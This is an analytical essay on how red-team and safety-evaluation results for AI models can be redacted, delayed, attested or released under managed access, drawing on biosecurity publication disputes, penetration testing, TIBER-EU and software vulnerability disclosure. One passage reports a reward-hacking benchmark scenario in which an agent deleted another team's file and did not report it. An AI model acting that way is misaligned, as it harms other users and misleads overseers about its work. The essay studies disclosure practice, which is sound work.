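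With totals, outsiders can check the arithmetic and compare systems that took the same test, but they can't check whether any single success was real or whether one weak spot produced most of them. Totals for small groups can also reveal what the developer meant to hide. Future of Privacy Forum (2023) describes this problem with personal data that Microsoft shared by zip code. Someone might have been able to identify individuals in thinly populated areas, so Microsoft added random noise to the figures for those zip codes. Noise is a poor remedy for red-team results, because small numbers often matter most. If the store randomly added or subtracted up to two leaks, readers could no longer tell a retest with no leaks from one with two. Merging small categories is usually safer.

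Someone can also recover a detail by comparing several reports that are each harmless alone. Suppose the store reports 12 leaks in 400 attempts, then says in its next report that it has dropped the gift-order scenario and corrects the total to 3 leaks in 390 attempts. A reader can subtract to find that the gift-order scenario leaked in 9 of 10 attempts, which would help a thief. The same can happen when a developer, an outside tester and a business partner describe the same exercise but remove different details. Whoever approves a redaction therefore needs to compare it with everything already published about the system and with what others plan to publish.

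A stand-in task avoids redaction by replacing the dangerous test with a harmless one that requires similar abilities. For example, a developer worried about help with pathogens might test whether a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work on a harmless microbe. The developer can then publish the task, the transcripts and the scoring rule in full, and outsiders can repeat the test. But they can't confirm the link between the harmless task and the dangerous one, and the argument depends almost entirely on that link. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists whether an assessment accurately measures the ability it claims to measure as a key consideration.

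A harmless stand-in task can overstate or understate the danger of the task it replaces. It overstates the danger if the dangerous task requires rare knowledge that the stand-in doesn't, and understates it if the model has learned the dangerous material unusually well. A stand-in also provides little evidence about safeguards, because a filter that detects dangerous subjects wouldn't normally be triggered by a harmless one. A developer could support the use of a stand-in by running both tests privately on several models and publishing how closely the results agree.

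In the H5N1 studies, a safer experiment was easier to publish, but its results applied less directly to the virus that people feared. The studies used ferrets in place of people, so even the complete papers could not prove that the altered viruses would spread between humans. Kawaoka's group had also worked with less virulent strains. The six dissenters cited this as a reason its data were less directly usable for harm, and they joined the rest of the board in supporting full publication.

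A developer can also show some raw evidence by publishing a few transcripts and withholding the rest. Readers can then see what the testers tried and whether they agree with the judges. However, the developer can pick flattering or dramatic examples. Choosing transcripts at random helps, but a small random sample usually misses a rare event. If the store published 10 of its 400 transcripts at random, there would be about a 73% chance that none of them contained a leak.

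Sampling the successes and the failures separately would be better. The failures are worth reading because the judges may have missed some successes. A modest sample can miss them too. If outsiders read 50 of the store's 388 supposed failures and found no leak, about 20 unnoticed leaks could plausibly remain among the others. The successes are harder to publish because their transcripts work as instructions. A public sample therefore tends to consist of failures and mild successes, and readers may conclude that the withheld successes were mild too.

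### Delay and the botulinum report

Delaying publication preserves more evidence than any of these methods if the details eventually come out. A developer can publish the finding now and the attack later, or hold back the whole finding until a fix exists. Software security has established conventions for such deadlines. But a hosted model may no longer be available when the details are published, and the publication date may depend on an event that never happens.

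In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers about a botulinum toxin from a sick baby. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health described it as the first new type in more than 40 years and reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it. The team withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal would normally have required. Helen Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed. Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision as responsible and knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted a paper for security reasons.

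The stated reason for secrecy was that no antitoxin worked against the toxin. Other laboratories could not test this claim because they had neither the sequence nor the bacterial strain that made the toxin. Eric Johnson (2014), who had studied botulinum for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that nobody could evaluate the discovery without access to the materials and information. He also thought the published experiments did not establish a new type.

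NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that government scientists had met the same refusal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked for the strain in 2011 so it could test the national stockpile of antitoxins, but did not receive it until January 2014. By that December, CDC official Robert Tauxe had said that the stockpiled antitoxins contained antibodies that protect against the toxin (Connecticut Public, 2014). Food and Drug Administration scientists who knew of the CDC's early results published the sequence the same month.

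In the full study, which followed in June 2015, researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that a licensed antitoxin completely blocked it in mice and in cell cultures. The original claim that no available treatment worked was therefore wrong. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that Arnon's team had used an older and weaker antitoxin, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. However, a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, reports that existing antitoxins neutralize this toxin much less efficiently than they do the familiar types.

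The CDC waited more than two years for the strain after first requesting it, and the public correction came less than a year after it arrived. If the strain had arrived in 2011, the CDC might well have found the error before the papers appeared. The sequence did not have to be published for this, because the CDC needed only the strain, which qualified laboratories can exchange under rules for dangerous agents.

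A reviewer for the journal had urged a different kind of delay, which was to wait a year or two and then publish everything. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought a paper without it had little value for medicine or defense. Fouchier, whose own H5N1 paper had waited months, asked why the team was in a hurry. The journal's editors replied that scientists ought to know about the toxin promptly. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Hannover, told NPR that the redaction was also bad for patients, because laboratories could not identify the new toxin in them without at least part of the sequence.

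The California department also told the media that federal agencies had requested the redaction, and later admitted that they hadn't. Federal officials had supported publication and had not recommended withholding the sequence. A reader who believed the first account would have thought that several agencies had independently judged the sequence too dangerous, when the decision came from the scientist whose claim was in question.

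Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, reviewed the affair in a commentary published alongside the 2015 study. He approved of publishing the warning without the sequence, but argued that the team could have shared the sequence confidentially with other researchers, who had to determine it again. He proposed that a third party with no stake in the research hold such data, or that a "sunset clause" require its eventual release. A clause with a fixed date would have worked better than the journal's plan, which tied release to the development of an antitoxin that turned out to be in the stockpile already.

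### Keeping test items private

The dangerous text in a red-team exercise is often the test itself, so evaluators may keep it private both to prevent misuse and to reuse it. But outsiders then can't inspect the questions.

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, has reports on 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the benchmark items private "so they stay out of training data." Some of the benchmarks consist of attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, so publishing those items would also be dangerous. The public sees a score for each model and a short description of the test. On the biological benchmark, for example, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

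Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers can't recover the number of runs from these percentages. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs, but 62.8% of 125 isn't a whole number, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

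One scenario that Faisal describes shows what readers miss when they can't see the items. An agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan counts that as reward hacking, though a reader might reasonably call it carelessness. If many of the other scenarios involve a similar judgment, the benchmark measures something broader than cheating, but only someone who has seen all 25 can tell whether they do.

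How much this matters depends on what a reader wants to know. Reasonable objections to individual scenarios probably wouldn't overturn a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, because both models faced the same scenarios, but they might overturn the gap between 2.9% and 3.3% that separates GPT-6.2 Astra from the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on the biological benchmark. The loss is greatest for anyone asking whether a model is safe enough to deploy, because a score of 1% means little if the attacks were easy, and the public can't judge how hard they were.

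Readers also have to trust whoever holds the questions. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, Anthropic and OpenAI use its security platform, and these two companies' models took the top seven places in the reward-hacking test. This warrants scrutiny but doesn't prove bias, since Gray Swan also says that every major frontier laboratory trusts it, which would include makers of models that scored badly. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises "reproducible transcripts, severity judgments, and raw attempt data" for clients who buy its private red teaming. A public reader would need much the same material to check one of the tracker's scores.

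Keeping test questions private can also fail. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them unless an agreement forbids it. Each new model tested adds to this exposure. Evaluators can regularly replace the questions and publish the retired ones, so that readers learn what kind of question the older scores were based on. But retired attacks may still be dangerous if some models remain vulnerable to them.

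Evaluators can also combine private tests with public ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one developed by the company, which tests whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used. Outsiders can examine the public parts of such an index even if they never see the rest. When an evaluator writes public and private questions of similar difficulty, a model that does far better on the public ones was probably trained on them.

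### Managed access

Managed access lets vetted people see the full material under agreed conditions and gives everyone else the conclusions those people reach. AI developers have begun to use it for safety evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company gives outside evaluators deep access to information it can't publish and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. This can give readers independent verification, but it doesn't let them reproduce the results themselves.

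In one case from biology, red teaming itself produced the restricted material. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous genes. Screening fits naturally at this step because, as *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* explains, it is where a digital design becomes a physical object. Microsoft researchers and partners from other organizations used AI design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, then tested whether the screening software would still flag them. According to Microsoft's summary of the study, thousands of variants got through. The team then developed and deployed improved screening software and published the results in *Science* on October 2, 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues).

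The paper disclosed the weakness and the repair, but the sensitive data went under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, reviews requests for the data, and approved users sign an agreement before they receive any. Keim had proposed a similar arrangement ten years earlier, and the NSABB had called for this kind of mechanism in 2012. Approved researchers can check the main claims against the data. Other readers can't, but they know that access is possible and that the paper's authors aren't the only ones who decide who gets it.

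The study combined managed access with delay, since the team deployed the improved software before publishing the paper. This protected DNA companies that had installed the update and made the weakness safer to discuss, just as the store could publish more about version 2.1 once every customer was using version 2.2.

Managed access fails if the gatekeeper is slow or has something to lose. Arnon's team controlled access to its strain, and the CDC waited more than two years. Vetting may also exclude people with a legitimate need because they work in the wrong country or for an unfamiliar institution, which was one of the NSABB's concerns about H5N1. Before the first request arrives, a gatekeeper has to answer questions like those Casadevall and colleagues raised, such as who counts as a responsible scientist and how the data will survive for later generations. If the access terms forbid users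 to publish criticism, outsiders may mistake their silence for agreement.

The risk of a leak also grows with every person admitted, so it makes sense to set stricter conditions for more dangerous material. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello to set the level of access to AI biology tools according to each tool's risk. The store could similarly let any security researcher who asks read the 388 failed attempts, with customers' details blacked out, but show the 12 successes only to an auditor. Whoever controls the material could also publish the number of requests, the number of refusals and the average wait, so that readers could tell if access was being handled slowly or self-interestedly without seeing any of the data.

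## How penetration-test reports divide what the client sees from what others see

In penetration testing, an organization hires specialists to break into its own computer systems before a criminal does. The full results routinely go to a few people, and the conclusions go to everyone else. The organization, known as the client, gets a report with enough detail to repeat every attack. Its customers and auditors usually get a summary or an attestation, a short signed statement that a test took place and met a standard.

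### From scoping to retest

A penetration test begins with a document that tells the testers what they may do. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST publishes for US federal agencies, calls this document the rules of engagement. The rules list the systems that the testers may attack and those that are off limits, the methods they may use, their working hours, and how they must store and delete what they collect. They also authorize acts that the client's policies would normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. If another company owns part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing as well.

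These rules limit what the result can show. If the client excludes its oldest database because it can't risk a crash, the report won't cover that database, however weak its security is. Testers also work to a deadline, which real attackers don't have.

Scarfone and colleagues say testers should keep a log during the test, with each entry giving at least the time, the tester's name, the testing machine, the target machine, the tool, the command and any comments. The client can then tell the testers' actions from those of a real intruder. The testers also remove false alarms from their findings. Examining the system by hand is usually more accurate for this than running a second automated tool, because two tools can make the same mistake.

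Suppose the online store hires a firm to test its ordering website, separately from its AI assistant. The firm finds that a logged-in customer can open someone else's order by changing the order number in the page's address. Its report includes screenshots of one test account reading another's order and lists the steps in enough detail for the store's programmers to follow them. It rates the flaw as high severity, perhaps using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public method that scores flaws from 0 to 10. It also explains that the flaw exists because the website checks whether a visitor is logged in but not whether the order is theirs, and recommends adding the missing check to every page that displays an order.

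After the programmers make the change, the firm repeats the same steps. Scarfone and colleagues write that a test team can verify a repair only by running "a mirror copy of the original test." They mention a cheaper alternative, in which the staff responsible sign a document describing their work, but warn that skipping the technical check is risky. Because the store has the steps, it can also repeat the attack later without the firm.

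Published standards differ on how much a report should contain. Scarfone and colleagues say a report should identify "system, network, and organizational vulnerabilities and their recommended mitigation actions." A report that stays inside the organization should also include the test method, results, analysis and a plan of action. They expect a client to need several formats of a report because it may have several audiences.

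*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, or PTES, covers a test from the first conversation with the client to the final report. It is meant to standardize reports too, because a testing standard that ignored them "would be useless." According to a summary by FutureLearn, an online course provider, PTES divides the report in two. Managers get an executive summary of the test's goals, main findings and business impact. Technical staff get a second part describing "the scope, information, attack path, impact and remediation suggestions." Even the managers' part needs to be specific about scope, since the sample text in PTES has blanks for the systems tested, the sensitivity of their data and the kinds of attack the client agreed to.

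The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017), written for the payment-card industry, is advisory and "does not replace or supersede requirements in any PCI SSC Standard." An organization can still make such guidance binding on itself. The University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard* requires a test every year and after any significant change, and requires testers to follow both the NIST guide and the PCI guidance. A statement that a test "followed PCI guidance" is therefore only as strong as the rule that required it.

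### What customers and auditors receive

Clients have good reason to keep the full report private. Scarfone and colleagues warn that test data would give an adversary "a blueprint and roadmap" for breaking in. Clients may therefore make outside testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and some bar testers from accessing the test data after they submit the final report. That reduces the risk of a leak but leaves the client with the only copy of the evidence. If a customer later doubts the client's summary, the testers may no longer have the records needed to check it.

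Suppose a hotel chain that orders supplies through the store's website asks for proof of testing. The store sends a letter signed by the testing firm: "From March 2 to 13 we tested the ordering website from the internet, using ordinary customer accounts and following NIST's guide. On April 4 we confirmed that the store had fixed every high-severity finding." If the letter is genuine, the hotel chain knows who tested what, when and by which method, and that the high-severity repairs passed a second test.

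The hotel chain can't tell how many flaws the testers found, how hard they looked, or whether the store left the medium-severity ones open. The letter also doesn't cover systems outside the scope, which the store chose, or changes made to the website since April. A testing firm could sign this letter whether it found no serious flaws or forty, as long as the store repaired them all. Many attestations omit even the sentence about repairs. Such a letter is good evidence that a test took place, but it does little to show that the website is secure.

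An auditor can sometimes read the full report at the client's office without taking a copy, which is a small form of managed access. The auditor's opinion is then better evidence than the letter because it is based on the findings themselves.

### Official red-team tests of European banks

The European Union has the most developed official scheme for dividing up penetration-test results. In 2018 the European Central Bank introduced TIBER-EU, a framework for tests in which hired attackers imitate the criminals or states most likely to target a particular bank. They attack the bank's live systems without most of its staff knowing. The current version is the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

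National authorities could choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, made tests of this kind compulsory for the most important financial firms from January 17, 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 8, 2025, sets the detailed rules. They cover banks whose failure would threaten the financial system, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the authority decides a particular firm doesn't warrant a test.

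The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which applies to the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, sets the normal interval between tests at no more than three years. TIBER-EU explains how to carry out DORA and the Commission's rules. Only DORA and those rules are legally binding, and they take precedence over TIBER-EU. Some provisions may change, because the Commission proposed amendments to DORA in November 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up the amendments in a copy of the text.

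A bank first appoints a small control team, which manages the test in secret. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank, and the control team picks at least three scenarios. The testers then spend at least 12 weeks trying to reach "flags," agreed targets inside the systems behind the bank's critical services. The bank's defenders, called the blue team, aren't told about the test. Test managers from the supervising authority approve the scope and plan and receive reports at least weekly.

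When the attack is over, the participants write five documents:

| Document | Writer | Readers | Main contents | What the writer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team test report | Testers | Control team, defenders, test managers | Flags reached and missed, methods that worked and failed, weaknesses and their causes | Sensitive information, if the test managers ask |
| Blue team test report | Defenders | Control team, testers, test managers | Attack steps they detected, with log entries, and their view of the testers' findings | Sensitive information, if the test managers ask |
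| Test summary report | Bank | Authority, supervisor, observers from other countries | Scope, attack paths, flags, weaknesses, causes and an outline of repairs | Detailed technical findings |
| Remediation plan | Bank | Authority, supervisor, observers from other countries | Each shortcoming, its repair, who is responsible and the expected completion | Sensitive information, if the test managers ask |
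| Attestation | Authority | Bank, supervisor, observers from other countries | Dates, scope, type of testers and a list of the documents examined | All findings |

The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders must submit theirs within ten weeks of the end of the attack. This gives the authority two records of the same events from people with different interests. If the testers exaggerated a success, the defenders might be able to show it from the bank's logs. An AI developer could produce a similar second record of an attack on a hosted model, because its servers can log the requests that outside testers send.

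The testers must also report their failures and any "leg-ups," meaning help the control team gave them when they were stuck. Readers need to know about leg-ups because a break-in that started with a password from the control team proves less about the bank's outer defenses than one that started from the internet.

The Commission's definition of sensitive information covers both of the usual reasons for redaction. It includes information that someone could readily use to attack the bank, as well as intellectual property, confidential business data and personal data that a malicious person could use to cause harm. The ECB gives machine names and network addresses as examples. The test managers can ask for these details to be left out, even though they are among the report's intended readers. They may not want a copy on their own systems, because that would give hackers another place to find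 the details. The control team must still give them any information about the test that they request, so they can get details that the written report omits.

The summary is harder to write because the bank has to explain how the attackers got in without enabling anyone to follow them. The Commission's rules require it to cover the attack paths, the weaknesses and how critical each one is. But the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) describes the summary as a "sanitised, high-level overview" for senior managers and authorities, and says that technical detail about weaknesses is "for the entity only." The test managers who approve the summary have already received both underlying reports, so they can check whether the bank has made a serious weakness sound minor. The public has no such protection when an AI developer condenses a private report into a system card.

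### What a bank's attestation establishes

The attestation has the fewest details of the five documents. It records the start and end dates, the services in scope, any that the testers did not get to, the outside companies involved, the length of the attack in days, and the documents that the authority examined. In the ECB's templates, published in its *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority attests that "the test was conducted in accordance with the requirements." The templates have no space for findings.

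A bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as a bank whose testers reached none. This is deliberate: the ECB says that a test will not end in a "pass or fail," and describes tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments." A pass mark would give banks more to fear from a thorough attack, and so a reason to look for gentle testers and narrow scopes. Without one, though, outsiders can't use the attestation to compare banks.

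Under TIBER-EU, the authority issues the attestation only after approving the summary and the remediation plan, so a reader can infer that the bank has a plan for repairs, but not that the bank has carried it out. A reader also can't work out from the attestation when the attack stopped. It gives the number of days the attack lasted, but in the ECB's templates the test ends when the bank delivers its summary, which can be 18 weeks or more after the last attack.

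The attestation must disclose whether the bank relied on "Article 5(3), second subparagraph," but Article 5 of the final rules has only two paragraphs. The entry evidently refers to the exception now in Article 7(2), under which a bank may, in exceptional circumstances, hire testers who don't meet every requirement. A reader who checked only Article 5 would miss this warning about the quality of the test.

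Readers can learn something from the attestation about how the test was run, because the authority can refuse to issue it. The ECB lists possible grounds for refusal, including foul play, testers who repeatedly fail to do their job, and a loss of secrecy that lets the defenders prepare. Under an earlier version of the framework, reproduced in *Closure phase*, the bank's board and its hired providers signed the attestation. The authority now signs it, so the signer was neither tested nor paid to do the testing.

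### How one authority accepts another's test

A bank that operates in ten countries could face ten penetration tests, each of which could crash a live system and would produce more documents to protect. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) avoids this through mutual recognition, in which authorities accept a test that one of them has led. The act gives this as the purpose of the attestation that a bank receives after a test, but it leaves banks "fully responsible" for any damage the tests cause.

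The bank's own authority normally leads. It informs the authorities of the other countries concerned, which have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign their own test manager. Observers receive the scope document, the summary, the remediation plan and the attestation. Under the ECB's framework, the bank should send the same documents, except the scope document, to any authority that took no part but has an agreement to share results. The attestation lets the receiving authority accept that the test was properly run, and the summary describes what the testers found.

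Recognition also depends on common rules about who may test. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other testers with two years each, and five references from earlier work. The large banks that the ECB supervises must always use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must use outsiders for every third test. The ECB hosts a center that checks whether each national version of TIBER-EU is compatible with the rest. An authority outside this system would have much less reason to rely on the attestation, especially if it could not read the summary.

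### The AI developer as client and publisher

A penetration test is valuable in large part because the client can check the result and has a strong reason to want the truth. The client has both the attack steps and the system, so it can rerun the attack, and it will suffer much of the harm if a criminal finds the flaw first.

Someone reading a system card also wants the truth, but usually can't rerun the test. The developer is both the client and the publisher, so it has the full findings and decides which of them the public will read.

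These two roles give the developer conflicting incentives, because a client benefits from learning about a flaw before its customers do, while a publisher benefits from good news. A developer may therefore test honestly in private and report selectively in public. It might also narrow the test in advance so that there is little bad news to withhold. Readers are less likely to notice this because it leaves no redactions. They could spot it more easily if developers published their rules of engagement, including which systems and harms were excluded and how long the testers had.

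The contrast with penetration testing is less sharp than it first appears. When the store orders a test mainly to satisfy the hotel chain, it too is both client and publisher. It can choose a cheap firm, exclude its weakest server and circulate only the letter. Scarfone and colleagues describe administrators who tighten their settings before an announced test and loosen them afterward. The hotel chain is in much the same position as the reader of a system card, but in one respect it is worse off, because a system card usually contains at least some results. Penetration testing is most useful to people who receive the full report, and it has never given outsiders much information.

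A defender of redaction can reply that outsiders don't need the details if someone competent reads them on their behalf. Bank customers never see a TIBER-EU report, but depend on a supervisor that sees the findings and can press the bank to fix its systems. A supervisor or an accredited testing firm could do the same for AI, and some developers already let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

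In the bank scheme, the authority's test managers approve the scope before the attack begins and can demand any information about the test. A bank can't hire testers whom the authority considers unqualified. The scheme suggests that outside evaluators of AI systems would need similar safeguards, since an evaluator who sees only what a developer chooses to provide can't know what is missing. Even with full access, an accredited firm would have less power than a supervisor, because it could refuse to sign but couldn't order a repair, and the developer might hire another firm. Banks pay their testers too, which is one reason the authority's involvement matters.

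AI tests also lack an agreed measure of success. Testers can usually tell whether they have reached a bank's payment system, but Wan and colleagues found that automated judges gave very different success rates for identical model outputs. Until evaluators agree on scoring rules, an AI test said to have "met the standard" could be demanding or easy, and an authority in one country would have little basis for accepting a test from another. A three-year interval would also be far too long for products that developers replace within months.

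Even if all this were in place, an attestation modeled on TIBER-EU would show the public only that a proper test had occurred. That may be enough if a supervisor can act on what it reads. Without such a supervisor, readers would need an attestation that covers the results as well as the procedure. For the store's assistant, an auditor might write: "We chose the 40 scenarios, read all 400 transcripts and confirm 12 leaks. We have seen everything the store removed, and none of it changes this count." A thief couldn't use that statement, and the hotel chain would learn more from it than from a certificate that the test had followed the rules.

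## How coordinated disclosure of software flaws times the release of details

A company that orders a penetration test can keep the full report secret permanently, but when someone finds a flaw in software that many organizations use, the custom is to keep the details secret only for a while. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a process in which a finder or coordinator first shares information about a flaw with the people who need it, then tells the public about the flaw and its remedy.

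### From private report to published detail

Suppose the online store's programmers can't repair the order-number flaw that the penetration testers found, because the faulty page belongs to shopping software that thousands of other shops also use. The testing firm reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the software. If the firm applies the deadlines of Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, the case might run as follows.

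| Date | Event | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The firm sends the vendor a private report with a proof of concept, which is working code or input that demonstrates the flaw | Nothing |
| March 3 | The vendor acknowledges the report, then repeats the steps and rates the severity | Nothing |
| March 8 | The firm announces that it has filed a report | The vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline of May 30 |
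| April 20 | The vendor releases an update and an advisory with a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a public catalog | Affected versions, severity and how to update |
| May 20 | The firm publishes its report | Everything, including the proof of concept |

CERT/CC divides coordinated disclosure into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. It adapted them from ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard on how vendors investigate and repair flaws. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories. The phases can recur or change order. In CERT/CC's example, each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently.

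That validation also helps outsiders. The vendor has the product, the proof of concept and a good reason to hope the report is wrong, so when it releases a security update, readers can be fairly sure the flaw was real. In the example, they learn this on April 20, a month before they can see the proof. If a vendor rejects a report or refuses to fix the flaw, Google Project Zero (2019) publishes the technical details early, with its own assessment of the vendor's response.

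Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix by day 104 can get an extension, but the team still publishes the details by day 120. For the shopping software, the extension would mean a fix by June 13 and publication by June 29. If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has only seven days.

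Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. From February 2015 to July 2025, under the deadline, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the other 60 without a fix. This looks like a large improvement, although Project Zero gives no counts for the earlier period and other changes in the industry may explain part of it. The team has granted 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor designs that affected much of the computer industry.

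The announcement on March 8 follows a trial that Project Zero began on July 29, 2025. Willis (2025) explains that a vendor often finishes a fix long before users receive it, because other companies must first build it into their own products. A phone maker, for example, may depend on a chip supplier's driver. If these companies know that a report exists, they can ask the supplier about it. The team therefore publishes the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but no technical details.

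Anyone can use Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* to judge how quickly a vendor responds, without knowing how any of the flaws work. On November 3, 2026, it listed 107 reports filed that year. Vendors had fixed 57 of them, in a median of 42 days, and another 44 were still within the deadline. The remaining six had passed it. Five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of the five had been open for 231 days. For 46 of the 57 fixes, the team did not know when the first user's device had received the update.

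### Checking a withheld claim later

Once the testing firm publishes its report on May 20, anyone with a copy of the old software can test whether the proof of concept works. If the firm exaggerated in March, other specialists will probably find out in May. This gives the firm a reason to be accurate from the start. Readers can also give more weight to an early notice from a finder whose previous notices proved correct.

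Coordinated disclosure depends on the finder keeping to the agreed date. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and privately notifies the volunteers and companies that maintain it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. By November 2, 2026, the program had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says that this human review limits how fast it can report flaws. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic also promises to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. It aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others, or after a fix, unless there is a compelling security reason to choose another date.

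Anthropic keeps a public ledger of coded fingerprints of its unpublished findings, so that readers can check the details against them later. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, followed the ledger and found that Anthropic had not revealed 10 findings that were past a 90-day limit in its policy. Another 168 would reach that limit within a month. The delays may have had good reasons, such as maintainers who needed more time, but outsiders could ask about them only because Anthropic had published both a deadline and a list.

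### Whether a proof of concept helps attackers or defenders more

The last step in the timetable, publishing the details, is the most contested because a proof of concept shows attackers exactly what to target. Google Project Zero replies that its code rarely works as a finished attack, because it usually demonstrates one flaw, and a real attack needs several in a row and a lot of further work. Skilled attackers can also study a security update to find what it repaired, so withholding the details after a fix mostly keeps defenders uninformed. Defenders can use the code to test whether a fix works, recognize attacks and decide which updates to install first. Project Zero adds that publishing an unfixed flaw does not substantially change how often attackers reuse its work, but gives no figures for this.

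*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records of files on 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume then rose by as much as 100,000 times.

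Supporters of secrecy can cite that surge as evidence that criminals copy what they read. Supporters of publication can reply that attackers had already used the flaws for most of a year without the victims knowing, and that many of the later attacks probably hit computers that had the fix installed. The 18 flaws are also unusual because the researchers selected flaws that attackers already knew about. Neither study separates the effect of publishing a proof of concept from the effect of simply announcing the flaw.

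In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2021) examined about 25,000 flaws published between 2016 and 2018, of which attackers were seen exploiting fewer than 4%. Public proof-of-concept code was among the better predictors of exploitation, even after they accounted for the vendor and the type of flaw. The code may have enabled some of those attacks, but researchers and attackers both prefer to work on flaws that matter, so the link would probably exist even if no attacker ever read a proof of concept. Early disclosure does seem to prompt vendors to release fixes sooner, but the extra harm from publishing working code is uncertain.

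### Where AI findings fit badly

Project Zero's main defense of publishing proofs of concept is weaker for AI models. An attack on a model is often a piece of text, and a proof of concept that gets past a safeguard may already be a finished attack that anyone can copy and paste.

The timetable also depends on a fix being possible. The shopping software's vendor can add the missing check, and the attack will then fail every time. But the store's AI assistant leaked orders in 12 of 400 attempts, and an update might reduce that rate without bringing it to zero. If the 30 days start when the developer announces an update, the tested scenarios could become public while reworded versions still work. A finder and a developer could instead agree beforehand on what success rate counts as fixed and on new scenarios for measuring it.

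An attack that works on one developer's model may also work on others, because developers train their models in similar ways. Project Zero normally reports a flaw only to the vendor and not to other affected organizations, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. An AI tester who followed that rule would leave every other affected developer exposed on the day of publication. If the tester told all of them, a leak would become more likely, and the slowest developer could delay publication for everyone. Companies that build products on someone else's model face the delay that Willis describes, since they may keep running an old version for months after the supplier has improved the model.

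Some of the most important findings concern a model's abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, rather than a malfunction in its code. The developer can restrict access to the model or add filters, but the ability remains, and a competitor's next model may have it too. The details may never become safe to publish, so following a deadline designed for software would mean either releasing them too early or waiving the deadline.

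If a developer publishes an attack after withdrawing or altering the hosted model, readers can't try it on the original version. Temporary secrecy is acceptable because readers can check the result later, so the developer would have to keep the tested version and its safeguards available until reviewers had used the published details on it.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI models

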